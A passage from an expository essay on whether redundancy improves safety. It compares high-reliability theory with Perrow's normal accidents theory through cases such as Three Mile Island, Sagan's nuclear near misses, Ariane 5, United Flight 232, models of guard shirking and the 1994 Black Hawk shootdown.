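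All of this costs money. Rochlin and colleagues argued that the Navy could not keep its carriers safe and effective below some minimum budget, because crews need enough time at sea. Schulman, a member of the Berkeley group, linked such organizations' strong and stable funding to the public's dread of accidents. A business whose failures the public doesn't fear might find it harder to pay staff to spend part of the day monitoring each other.

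### From structure to attentiveness

Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, shifted the emphasis from how an organization arranges its people to what they notice. With Kathleen Sutcliffe and others, he argued that reliable organizations depend on mindfulness, meaning a detailed awareness of what is happening and the ability to act on it. Because conditions keep changing, people must vary their actions to stay reliable, but they should keep looking for trouble and making sense of it in the same way.

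Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, summarize the five habits that Weick and Sutcliffe identified:

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat a small lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere, and do not take past success as proof of safety.
- Reluctance to simplify: they use cross-checks and job rotation, and hire people with unusual backgrounds, to avoid settling too quickly on one explanation.
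- Sensitivity to operations: they work together to maintain an up-to-date picture of the whole system.
- Commitment to resilience: they prepare to contain errors as well as prevent them.
- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever that person's rank.

Redundancy is still part of this account. The second habit, for example, could make two checkers more independent, because people with different backgrounds are less likely to overlook the same problem. But the theory implies that two organizations with the same number of checkers can have very different accident rates, depending on how attentively the checkers work. Roberts writes that the organizations in the original study did not achieve reliability through redundancy alone.

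Mindfulness is harder to measure than the number of people on a channel. After an accident, observers can easily conclude that the staff were not mindful enough, and after ten years without one, that they were. A fair test would have to measure mindfulness first and then see which organizations had accidents.

More recent research has mostly addressed a different question. Prowle, Biedermann and colleagues (2024), in *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, interviewed 17 managers and reviewed 672 documents at a German and a British air traffic control provider. They found that high-reliability principles applied mainly in operations, while departments only loosely connected to air traffic worked much like those in ordinary organizations. This supports the description of how controllers work, but it cannot show that their habits keep aircraft apart.

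### Chosen for their success

The Berkeley group picked organizations that already had excellent records. Leveson and colleagues object that this cannot show whether those organizations succeeded because of their practices. If 9 out of 10 organizations with excellent records use constant cross-checks, and 9 out of 10 with poor records do too, the cross-checks do not explain the difference. The group had no such comparison. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged in 1987 that their comparisons with other organizations were far from complete, and Roberts concedes that in most of the field's research, cases are still chosen for their success.

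The good records also have other explanations. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers built so much slack into it. The designers divided the sky into sectors with controlled handoffs and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The high-reliability researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. The people in these organizations also knew almost everything about how their technology worked, which is not true of most organizations that handle dangerous technology.

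On this view, redundancy worked at these sites because it protected against random failures in a sound design. It does much less against a flaw in the design. Leveson and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal that engineers had expected. The software registered this as a touchdown and shut off the engines. Every part did what its specification required, so a second computer running the same software would probably have shut them off too.

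Critics have also questioned how exceptional the records were. Roberts once proposed counting an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that almost any organization still in business would pass. A carrier that lost an aircraft on 1 landing in every 1,000 would lose 250 aircraft in 250,000 landings, but it would still pass with 249,750 safe landings. They add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other hazardous activities. The arresting-gear record is compatible with this because it covers only one of many ways to lose an aircraft.

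Above all, the researchers never saw redundancy vary on its own. The carriers combined many listeners with constant training, rotation, authority to stop operations and a large budget. The 1987 study came closest to a comparison with the ship that had shortened preparation, but that was evidence about training. Observation alone cannot show which practices matter. Roberts illustrates this with an apocryphal story about an army gun crew. Each time the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with an arm out and a fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a First World War veteran recognized the gesture as holding the horses, which the army no longer used. Some of the checks on a carrier might also be obsolete.

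According to Bourrier, the researchers reply that they chose successful organizations deliberately and never meant to test a large sample. Most earlier work had studied disasters, and they wanted to know how these organizations ran on ordinary days. Studies of disasters have a similar weakness, since a practice found at every accident site may be just as common where nothing goes wrong. The researchers also did not offer their findings as a recipe for reliability. Rochlin would have preferred the label "reliability-seeking", which does not imply that an organization has met an absolute standard. According to Dekker and colleagues, La Porte warned in 1996 that the characteristics might be necessary but not sufficient.

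This reply is reasonable but limited. A few successful cases can show that people can run dangerous technology for years with very few disasters. They can also show that a practice is unnecessary if one of the successful organizations lacks it, as they do for rapid rotation. They don't show this for redundancy, because all the sites had it, but the same is true of everything else the sites had in common, and nearly every large organization has some redundancy.

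Bourrier later made the kind of comparison the first studies lacked by observing several nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon. Staff at some plants often adjusted the rules informally, while staff at others rarely did, and Bourrier attributed the difference to how each plant was organized. The study did not compare how many accidents the plants had. Even accident counts would not show how safe an organization is if it can have narrow escapes that never appear in its accident record. Sagan searched for such escapes in the archives of the US nuclear forces.

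## How can a backup cause an accident?

In 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident led Perrow to write *Normal Accidents*, which argues that engineers cannot make some technologies safe by adding safeguards, and that the safeguards can cause accidents. Sagan searched the records of the US nuclear forces to see whether Perrow or the high-reliability researchers better explained how such organizations work.

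### Four small failures

*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by Perrow (2001), traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them, but the four interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, because the designers had not considered what pockets of steam in the cooling system might do. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made matters worse. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours later with the insight that kept the whole core from melting. The newcomer may have had an advantage because the crew had spent those two hours acting on the wrong explanation.

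Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He called it a normal accident because it followed from the plant's design, not because such accidents are common.

Systems prone to normal accidents have two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can cause trouble in a seemingly unrelated place. On an assembly line, which Perrow calls linear, a fault in the middle holds up the work in a way everyone can follow. A tightly coupled system has little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. A university is loosely coupled because it can find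 a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a decision.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time to consult and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity calls for local control, because only the operators can make sense of an unexpected interaction. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to have both. According to *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019), the high-reliability researchers disagreed because they thought a capable organization could switch between central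 and local control as conditions changed.

### Safeguards as extra parts

A safeguard can break like any other part. Dulac and colleagues describe a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. The builders had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. It broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted.

Safeguards also add interactions. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, but if each part gets a backup, the 20 parts can form 190. In most pairs, the two parts will never affect each other, but the designers have to find the pairs in which they might. The psychologist James Reason observed that elaborate layers of defense also make a system opaque to its operators and leave them with little to do but watch.

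An incident during the Cuban missile crisis shows how a safeguard can link two small errors. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation includes it in a list of nuclear mishaps based mainly on Sagan's research. Around midnight on October 25, 1962, a guard at a military center in Duluth shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence. He set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, because they knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis. The aircraft were already moving when a car raced from the command center to stop them.

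### Sagan's test

The record of the US nuclear forces seemed to support the high-reliability researchers. The forces had many backups and had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined the accidents and near misses behind this record. If the high-reliability researchers were right, the backups should have caught errors and the organizations should have learned from them. Perrow's theory implied instead that small faults would combine in unexpected ways and that the safeguards would cause some of the trouble.

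On November 24, 1961, a motor overheated at a relay station in Colorado that carried every link between the headquarters that commanded the US bombers and the air-defense headquarters. The bomber headquarters lost all contact with air defense and, through it, with three early-warning radars, including one at Thule in Greenland. The links were supposed to take independent routes, so their failure seemed to mean either an attack or an extraordinary coincidence, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines.

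The mistaken belief that the links were independent made this breakdown more dangerous. Suppose that each of two links fails 1 day in 1,000, and that an officer puts the chance of an attack on any day at 1 in 100,000. If the links are independent, both fail by chance only 1 day in a million, so when both go dead, the officer should think an attack ten times more likely than a breakdown. If both depend on a relay station that fails 1 day in 1,000, a breakdown is about a hundred times more likely than an attack.

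A different kind of backup settled the question in 1961. The crew of a B-52 bomber flying near Thule radioed the radar station and reported that no attack had taken place.

### The bomber over Thule

By 1968 the air-defense headquarters had three ways of knowing whether the Thule base was still there: a direct radio link, a second link relayed by a B-52 bomber on patrol nearby, and a bomb alarm. The alarm normally showed green at command posts, but turned yellow if the sensor lost contact and red if the sensor detected the flash of a nuclear explosion.

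On January 21, 1968, fire broke out in the bomber on patrol, which was carrying four nuclear bombs. The crew bailed out before they could report to headquarters. The empty plane flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles away. The bombs' conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion, but the bombs' design at the time could not be trusted to prevent one.

If one of the bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, the bomb alarm would have turned red and both radio links would have gone dead, as headquarters would have expected in a Soviet nuclear attack on the base. Headquarters staff would have had little reason to suspect the bomber, because the map of flight routes that the president had approved showed none near Thule. The aircraft that helped to rule out an attack in 1961 would have caused the false signal and been unable to correct it.

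A crash in a slightly different place could have caused confusion even without a nuclear explosion. J. Jason Wentworth reports that a friend who worked at Thule recalled the bomber narrowly missing the building that the bomb-alarm cables ran through. If this second-hand account is right, headquarters could have lost the alarm and the bomber at the same time, leaving only the direct radio link.

According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended its airborne alert flights the day after the crash. Ending them removed the hazard, whereas a fourth communication link would only have made a false signal less likely.

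### How close were the near misses?

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the records better. According to Perrow, Sagan also found two other reasons for accidents. Conditions were too uncertain for people in these organizations to fully understand what was happening, and groups within the organizations protected their own interests. As a result, training was often ineffective, and staff learned nothing from some accidents or drew the wrong lessons.

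In a passage reprinted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that politicians had asked the officers to do the impossible. The weapons always had to be ready to fire on command but could never explode by accident or without authority. Steps that make one kind of error rarer can make the other more common, as with the reviewers of a shuttle launch. Sagan did not think the officers incompetent. He judged that the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected.

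Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take the same near misses as evidence of luck or of strong defenses. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all of them would be 82%. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 each time, the chance would be 98%. Survival is likely at either level of risk, so it is weak evidence for deciding between luck and strong defenses.

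The incidents are better evidence about how backups fail. They show that even a well-funded and disciplined organization can believe its communication lines are independent when they are not. In some of the incidents, the backups worked. In November 1979, an exercise tape running on a computer caused screens at four command centers to show a massive Soviet attack. The four displays could not serve as checks on each other because the same tape produced them all, but staff found that neither a radar station they contacted nor the satellites had detected any missiles. They called off the emergency within six minutes.

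### The same fault in both computers

Engineers have found similar problems in machines. *Redundancy Killers* (1998), a paper on safety-critical design, explains that one backup's failure can cause another's, or a single event can cause both to fail.

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, which measured its position and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was on standby in case the other failed. On the rocket's first flight, on June 4, 1996, both stopped after about 37 seconds. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the standby unit stopped first and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second. Downer gives the opposite order, but either way the standby unit didn't help.

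Both units ran software written for the earlier Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the sensors before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, when it no longer had any purpose. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number in this program exceeded 32,767, the largest value that fit in the 16 bits set aside for it. Both units registered this as a fault and shut down. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

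The reliance on a backup also influenced how the designers handled errors. They specified that a unit should shut down whenever it detected an error of this kind. That is sensible if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the other unit will probably still work. Here the hardware in both units was working, and the Inquiry Board thought they could have kept supplying their best estimates. Because the rule shut them down, an otherwise harmless error in an unneeded program led to the loss of the rocket.

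A third identical unit would have shut down too. A unit with different software might have survived, but only if its programmers had not made the same assumption about the rocket's path. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so a second team working from the same document could have made the same mistake. Downer reports that in experiments, differently designed backups were safer than identical ones, but not as safe as the multiplication rule predicts for independent backups.

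Components with different designs can also fail together because they share an environment. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which the crew restarted after the plane dropped out of the cloud. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. Engines from four different manufacturers might have failed in the ash too.

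### Damage that spreads

United Airlines Flight 232 was a DC-10 with three hydraulic systems, each with its own fluid. Each flight control used at least two of them, so the pilots could still steer if any one system failed. On July 19, 1989, a disk in the tail engine burst, and the debris disabled all three. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, the systems worked separately but ran close together in the tail, where there was little space.

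Suppose each hydraulic system fails on 1 flight in 1,000. Three independent systems would all fail on 1 flight in a billion. But if an engine burst cuts through all three on 1 flight in 10 million, the risk of losing all three is about 100 times higher. Adding a fourth system in the same place would barely reduce this risk. In 1985, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost all four of its hydraulic systems when a bulkhead ruptured, because all four came together in the damaged part of the tail.

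The pilots of Flight 232 steered by changing the thrust of the two wing engines, while an off-duty instructor traveling as a passenger worked the throttles. This was overlap in Landau's sense, since the engines' main job was to push the aircraft forward but they could also be used to steer it. The plane crashed on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 111 of the 296 people aboard died. Investigators later found in simulators that a safe landing had been practically impossible.

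The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind, and recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power. But it did want more redundancy in inspections, and called for a "second set of eyes" on critical parts. Inspectors had examined the disk six times while it was in service, using a fluid that makes cracks visible. By the last inspection, the disk had a crack nearly half an inch long, which the inspector should have found. The NTSB suggested that the inspector may have paid little attention to that area because it rarely showed cracks. A second inspector with the same expectation might also have looked too quickly.

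Damage can pass directly from a part to its backup. In the joint that failed on Challenger, a second rubber seal backed up the first, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail.

### When more engines are worse

Perrow wrote, in a line that Downer quotes, "Two engines are better than one, four better than two". Downer's imaginary aircraft, which is safer with two engines than with four, is a counterexample. On any flight, each of its engines has a 1% chance of exploding and a 9% chance of merely stopping. If the engines are independent, an aircraft with *n* of them is lost with probability

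1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ.

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine explodes, and the last is the chance that all of them stop without exploding.

| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop without exploding | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 9.00% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.81% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.01% | 3.9% |

The second engine is well worth having because it nearly eliminates the risk of losing all power. Each further engine has little of this risk left to remove, but adds almost another 1% chance of an explosion.

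The result depends on how often a failing engine explodes. With these unreliable engines, four would be safer than two if fewer than about 1 failure in 22 were an explosion. The limit is much stricter with better engines. If each engine fails on only 1 flight in 10,000, two independent engines both fail on 1 flight in 100 million, so adding two more makes the aircraft less safe if more than about 1 failure in 20,000 destroys the aircraft. A backup can add less safety when the parts are already reliable, so its own dangers matter more.

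Real engine failures are less simple. Even the disk burst on Flight 232 did not destroy the aircraft at once. Engine cases must contain a broken blade, but the FAA considers it impractical to build one that can contain a whole disk. Manufacturers therefore have to prevent disks from bursting and keep vital systems out of the path of the debris.

### The part that manages the backups

A backup is useful only if someone or something detects that the first unit has failed. When an airliner's engine stops, an electronic supervisor detects the failure, cuts off the fuel, adjusts the rudder and compensates for the missing thrust. An error by the supervisor can cause an accident even when the other engines are working.

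Manufacturers cannot solve this by duplicating the supervisor, because they would then need another device to choose between the two. Von Neumann's vote counter had the same problem. Downer quotes a 1993 report to the FAA, according to which such devices "just have to work correctly". Engineers hope to make these devices simpler than the equipment being managed, but the devices often become complicated too.

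One reason is that parts can fail in unexpected ways. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upward after an accelerometer failed. The aircraft had a backup, but according to Downer, the designers had assumed that a failed accelerometer would always read zero volts, and this one gave a high voltage that the computer mishandled.

In June 1980 a single faulty chip caused displays at several US command centers to show incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines and other crews prepared missiles for launch. Staff soon recognized a false alarm because the numbers made no sense, but it happened again three days later. Having several command centers could not protect against the fault because the same equipment sent false data to all of them.

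A person can manage the backups instead, but people make mistakes too. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 responded to trouble in one engine by shutting down the other, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Downer notes that regulators assess pilots separately from aircraft. Having a pilot manage the backups can therefore make the aircraft look more reliable in the calculations without making the flight safer.

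### The exchange of 1994

La Porte, Rochlin, Perrow and Sagan argued over *The Limits of Safety* in 1994. According to Haavik and colleagues, La Porte and Rochlin considered Perrow's theory compatible with high-reliability theory. They thought Perrow had correctly described how accidents can happen in complex systems, and that high-reliability research could help explain why such accidents happen less often than expected. Sagan considered the theories incompatible. Perrow held that no organization can control a complex, tightly coupled system indefinitely, while the high-reliability researchers believed that an organization with the right abilities can.

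Perrow welcomed Sagan's book, describing it as "the enhancement of a theory of accidents" in the title of his article. But in *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that Sagan's addition of interest groups and power replaces the original theory instead of expanding it. Sagan built on this approach in 2004, arguing that guards shirk and take bigger risks when they have backups.

Critics also object that no evidence could refute Perrow's theory. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons. However long a system runs without a normal accident, one may still happen later. And when an accident happens, an analyst can decide whether it was "normal" by choosing where the system begins and ends. Silvast and Kelman still want designers to consider the theory, because they think society keeps building dangerous systems as if the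 theory were false.

In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow conceded a related weakness, that the chart of complexity and coupling might be partly circular. A low accident rate may have suggested to Perrow that a system was loosely coupled, and Perrow may then have looked for evidence of that.

However, Perrow did not count every disaster as a normal accident. According to the encyclopedia entry, Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Even so, Perrow notes in *Normal Accidents* that tests of a new safety system helped produce the Chernobyl meltdown. If the best-known disasters of the 1980s fall outside the theory, it explains fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. Hopkins also objects that it applies to only a very small category of accidents.

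Any accident record is compatible with the claim that an accident will happen eventually, but evidence could refute a version of the theory that predicted how often accidents happen. For example, if a type of plant had a normal accident once every 1,000 years of operation on average, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 plant-years would be only about 1 in 22,000.

Leveson and colleagues roughly compare Perrow's chart with accident records. The chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, and airliners rarely crash. It puts mining and most manufacturing in safer categories, though mines and some factories have high accident rates. This is good evidence that the chart does not predict accidents in general, but weaker evidence against Perrow's main claim, which concerns only accidents from unforeseen interactions.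 Perrow attributes most mining accidents to the preventable failure of a single component.

Perrow also argued that catastrophes are rare because a toxic release becomes a disaster like Bhopal only if, for example, the wind blows toward a town and the people there have no warning. The US government counted 17 releases over 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal in other circumstances. That makes near misses better evidence than deaths, but normal accidents still have to be defined clearly enough to count. Haavik and colleagues report that the debate ended in deadlock.

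### Reliable but unsafe

An accident can happen even when every part works as intended, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson and colleagues argue that the two sides could not settle their debate because both confused reliability with safety. The high-reliability researchers assumed that an organization would be safe if every person and part worked reliably, and Perrow assumed in his definitions that an accident begins with a failure.

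People can cause such accidents through decisions that seem reasonable individually. Before a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo and the timetable, and none of them could see how their decision would interact with the others. A second person checking each decision might not have helped if that person had looked at the same part of the problem.

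Reliability and safety also differ for whole plants. Leveson and colleagues report that the calculated average time between failures for nuclear plants of Chernobyl's design is 10,000 years, which makes them very reliable by this measure. Conversely, a chemical plant that never operates is completely unreliable because it produces nothing, but perfectly safe because it harms nobody.

This criticism applies better to Perrow's definitions than to his account of Three Mile Island, where correct but misleading readings played a large part. Perrow and Leveson also agree that redundancy offers little protection against unforeseen interactions, but they differ over what to do about it. Perrow wanted society to abandon some of the most dangerous systems and to shrink or completely redesign others. Leveson and colleagues consider this too pessimistic because it treats complexity as a property of a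 whole industry, when engineers can often choose a simpler design. Perrow's own examples partly support them. The jet engine is less complex than the piston engine it replaced, and air traffic control became more loosely coupled when controllers could keep aircraft in separate lanes.

Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, citing an earlier book by Leveson but giving no figures that compare the methods. They prefer changes that can prevent an error without adding anyone to look for it, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or shaping two connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong cable. In a 2024 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Leveson credits simple mechanical safeguards for the fact that no nuclear bomb has exploded by accident. These safeguards relied on principles such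 as isolation, which means keeping stray electricity away from the parts that fire the bomb.

Simpler designs also have drawbacks. Perrow writes that Canadian nuclear reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. And designers cannot remove every hazard in advance, especially in a technology they do not fully understand. Dulac and colleagues recommend preparing for unforeseeable accidents as well, just as a shipbuilder provides lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink.

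## Do people check less carefully when someone else is checking too?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. *The Limits of Safety* had dealt largely with alarms, communication links and warning systems, while the new paper examined how people are affected when an organization gives them backups.

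Sagan warns that each person tries less hard when others share the task, and that the group then catches less. These two claims need different evidence, because the first can be true without the second. Suppose a lone guard notices 75% of intruders, but when a second guard joins, both try less hard and each notices only 60%. If they miss intruders independently, together they still notice 84%.

### Insiders, shirking and overconfidence

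Sagan's first reason for doubting extra guards is common-mode failure, and in a guard force the common cause can be one of the guards. Each extra guard is another person who might help the attackers, just as each extra engine on Downer's imaginary aircraft is another engine that can explode. If 1 guard in 1,000 would help attackers, and one traitor is enough to defeat the rest, doubling the force from 10 to 20 raises the chance of having a traitor from about 1% to about 2%.

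Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe how two guards killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi on October 31, 1984. Gandhi had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. After a series of death threats, officials prepared for an attack from outside and posted extra security staff at her residence. Gandhi refused to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, and two of them planned the assassination together. One was a newly added guard, and the other was a long-serving bodyguard and Gandhi's personal favorite.

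Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Guards may make up a large share of the people who can reach the valuables, so this figure doesn't show that they are less honest than other employees.

The second reason is social shirking, which experimental psychologists usually call social loafing. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. The crash apparently happened because someone had installed switches upside down, and more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. If each of 100 reviewers had even a 5% chance of noticing the mistake, independently of the others, all of them would have missed it less than 1% of the time. So the reviewers either tended to miss the same things or had almost no chance of noticing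 this one. Shirking could explain that, but it could also be that hardly anyone's job included looking at the switches. The risk analyst George Apostolakis raised a similar doubt about the guards, pointing out that an added guard may not be able to perform the required function, in which case the guard isn't a backup.

Overcompensation is the third reason. Norman's examples are drivers who go faster because they wear seat belts, and operators who run a machine past its first limit because a second detector will stop it. Norman gives no measurements for either. At a nuclear site, managers who feel well protected might start more dangerous projects. The public could then be in more danger even if the guards worked as carefully as before, because the guards would have more to protect.

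### How many guards are too many?

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, restated and then changed. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each, three are 45% effective each, and six are useless. If the guards are independent and one success is enough, *n* guards who are each effective with probability *e* succeed with probability

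1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Bunn's main change was to multiply each guard's effectiveness by a constant instead of subtracting 15 points. With a multiplier of 0.85, each guard is about 64% effective in a group of two and about 54% effective in a group of three. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole group.

| Guards | No shirking | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
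|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, adding a second guard helps, adding a third does slight harm, and five guards do worse than one. With the 0.85 multiplier, the group's performance peaks near 92% at five guards and then declines slowly. With 0.95, it approaches 100% and stays there well beyond the group sizes in the table. Each guard tries less hard as the group grows in all three versions, but the group's performance soon collapses only in Sagan's.

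Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities around the world use large guard forces, so the people who run them evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. This is weak evidence, since Sagan had pointed out that leaders have political reasons to add guards after a disaster whether or not the guards help. But a model in which six guards accomplish nothing is still hard to believe. More importantly, Bunn points out that nobody had published data on how strong the effect is, so Sagan's argument is a reason to investigate guard numbers, not to keep them low.

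Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modeled a team whose members choose their own level of effort. An error causes a crash only if everyone misses it, and everyone then suffers the same punishment. Being careful takes effort, and it takes more the closer a member gets to missing nothing. In a larger team, any one member's care is less likely to make the difference between a crash and no crash. Cheng proved that each member therefore always becomes less careful as the team grows.

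Whether the team as a whole gets worse depends on how fast the effort required rises as each checker becomes more careful. Suppose that halving one's miss rate always takes the same extra effort, whether from 20% to 10% or from 10% to 5%. The share of errors that gets past the whole team is then the same whatever the team's size. If a lone checker would choose to miss 1% of errors, two checkers would each choose to miss 10% and three about 22%, so 1% would still get past them all.

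If each halving of the miss rate instead takes twice as much effort as the one before, a second checker helps. Two people who would each miss 1% alone each miss about 5% when paired, and together they miss about 0.2%. Near-perfect care takes so much effort here that relaxing a little saves a lot of it, and nobody relaxes very far. The pair is five times better than one person, but about twenty times worse than the multiplication rule predicts for two people who each stay at 1%. If the effort rises more slowly than in the first example, adding people makes the team worse.

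### What a larger group can do

Bunn also listed ways that adding guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected the attackers to outgun them. They might stay and fight if there were enough of them to win. Bunn sketched a model in which a lone guard is 10% effective and each added guard makes everyone more effective, up to a force of ten. In this model, nine guards are each 43% effective but almost 100% effective as a group.

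A larger force can also deal better with a traitor. If one guard changes sides during an attack by three people, a force of five guards is in serious trouble, but a force of 20 is little affected. Only a force with enough people can apply a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. The United States routinely uses this rule for handling nuclear weapons, and the Russian forces that guard nuclear weapons require three people.

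The rule protects against one traitor but not against a cause that affects both people. Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to open the vault together, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Keeping Gandhi's two killers together would not have stopped them either, because they had conspired.

How an organization adds people also matters. If a plant gets more guards on duty by making existing staff work longer hours, they will be tired. If it hires in a hurry, it may shorten training and skimp on background checks, which makes an insider threat more likely. Bunn cites interviews with guards that suggest all of this was happening at some US plants after 2001.

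Bunn proposed measuring how the number of guards affects a site's defense by using the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already hold, which involve weapons similar to those in laser tag. These tests could show whether 20 guards defend a site better than 10, but they would be poor at detecting shirking, because the guards know when a test is taking place and shirking is most likely on an ordinary night when nothing has happened for years.

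### Hiring faster than supervising

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation to find out which of Sagan's three mechanisms could reduce security. The simulated managers hire guards whenever security seems too low, but they notice changes only after a delay.

With only the insider problem included, security rose and then fell because the managers hired more guards than they could supervise. Some guards helped the attackers, and the managers responded by hiring still more. Shirking on its own wasted guards without making security collapse, but it made the insider problem worse, because lazier guards led to more hiring. Overcompensation on its own did not reduce security either, but it led the managers to open more risky facilities, which needed more guards, until the insider problem set in. Security recovered when the managers increased their capacity to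 supervise along with the number of guards.

These results depend on numbers that Ghaffarzadegan had to assume. In a conference version of the paper, each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 20% larger than necessary and to 60% when it is 50% larger, but never below 55%. If a site needs ten fully attentive guards, 12 guards do the work of only 8.4, and it takes about 18 to do the work of ten. Adding a few guards therefore backfires in this model, but further hiring eventually makes up for the shirking because of the 55% floor, which Sagan's model doesn't have.

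*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), another reply to Sagan, distinguished the logic of designing a system from the logic of operating it. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Carroll thought redundancy's most important effect was to make people feel safe. A designer can include two checkers, but whether they provide redundancy in practice depends on what each thinks the other is doing.

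### Two helicopters over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters enforcing a no-fly zone for Iraqi aircraft shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In theory, several people could have prevented the mistake. Two pilots were supposed to identify a target before firing, and the crew of a radar plane was tracking friendly aircraft in the area.

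The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, took them for Iraqi ones and asked the second pilot to confirm. The second pilot flew past too and reported seeing two helicopters. The second pilot had not been able to identify them and was relying on the leader's judgment, but the leader took the report as confirmation. On the radar plane, one controller was responsible for aircraft heading to the zone and another for aircraft inside it. The Black Hawks had entered the zone but were still on the first controller's radio frequency. Neither controller was following them closely, and nobody on the plane warned the fighters.

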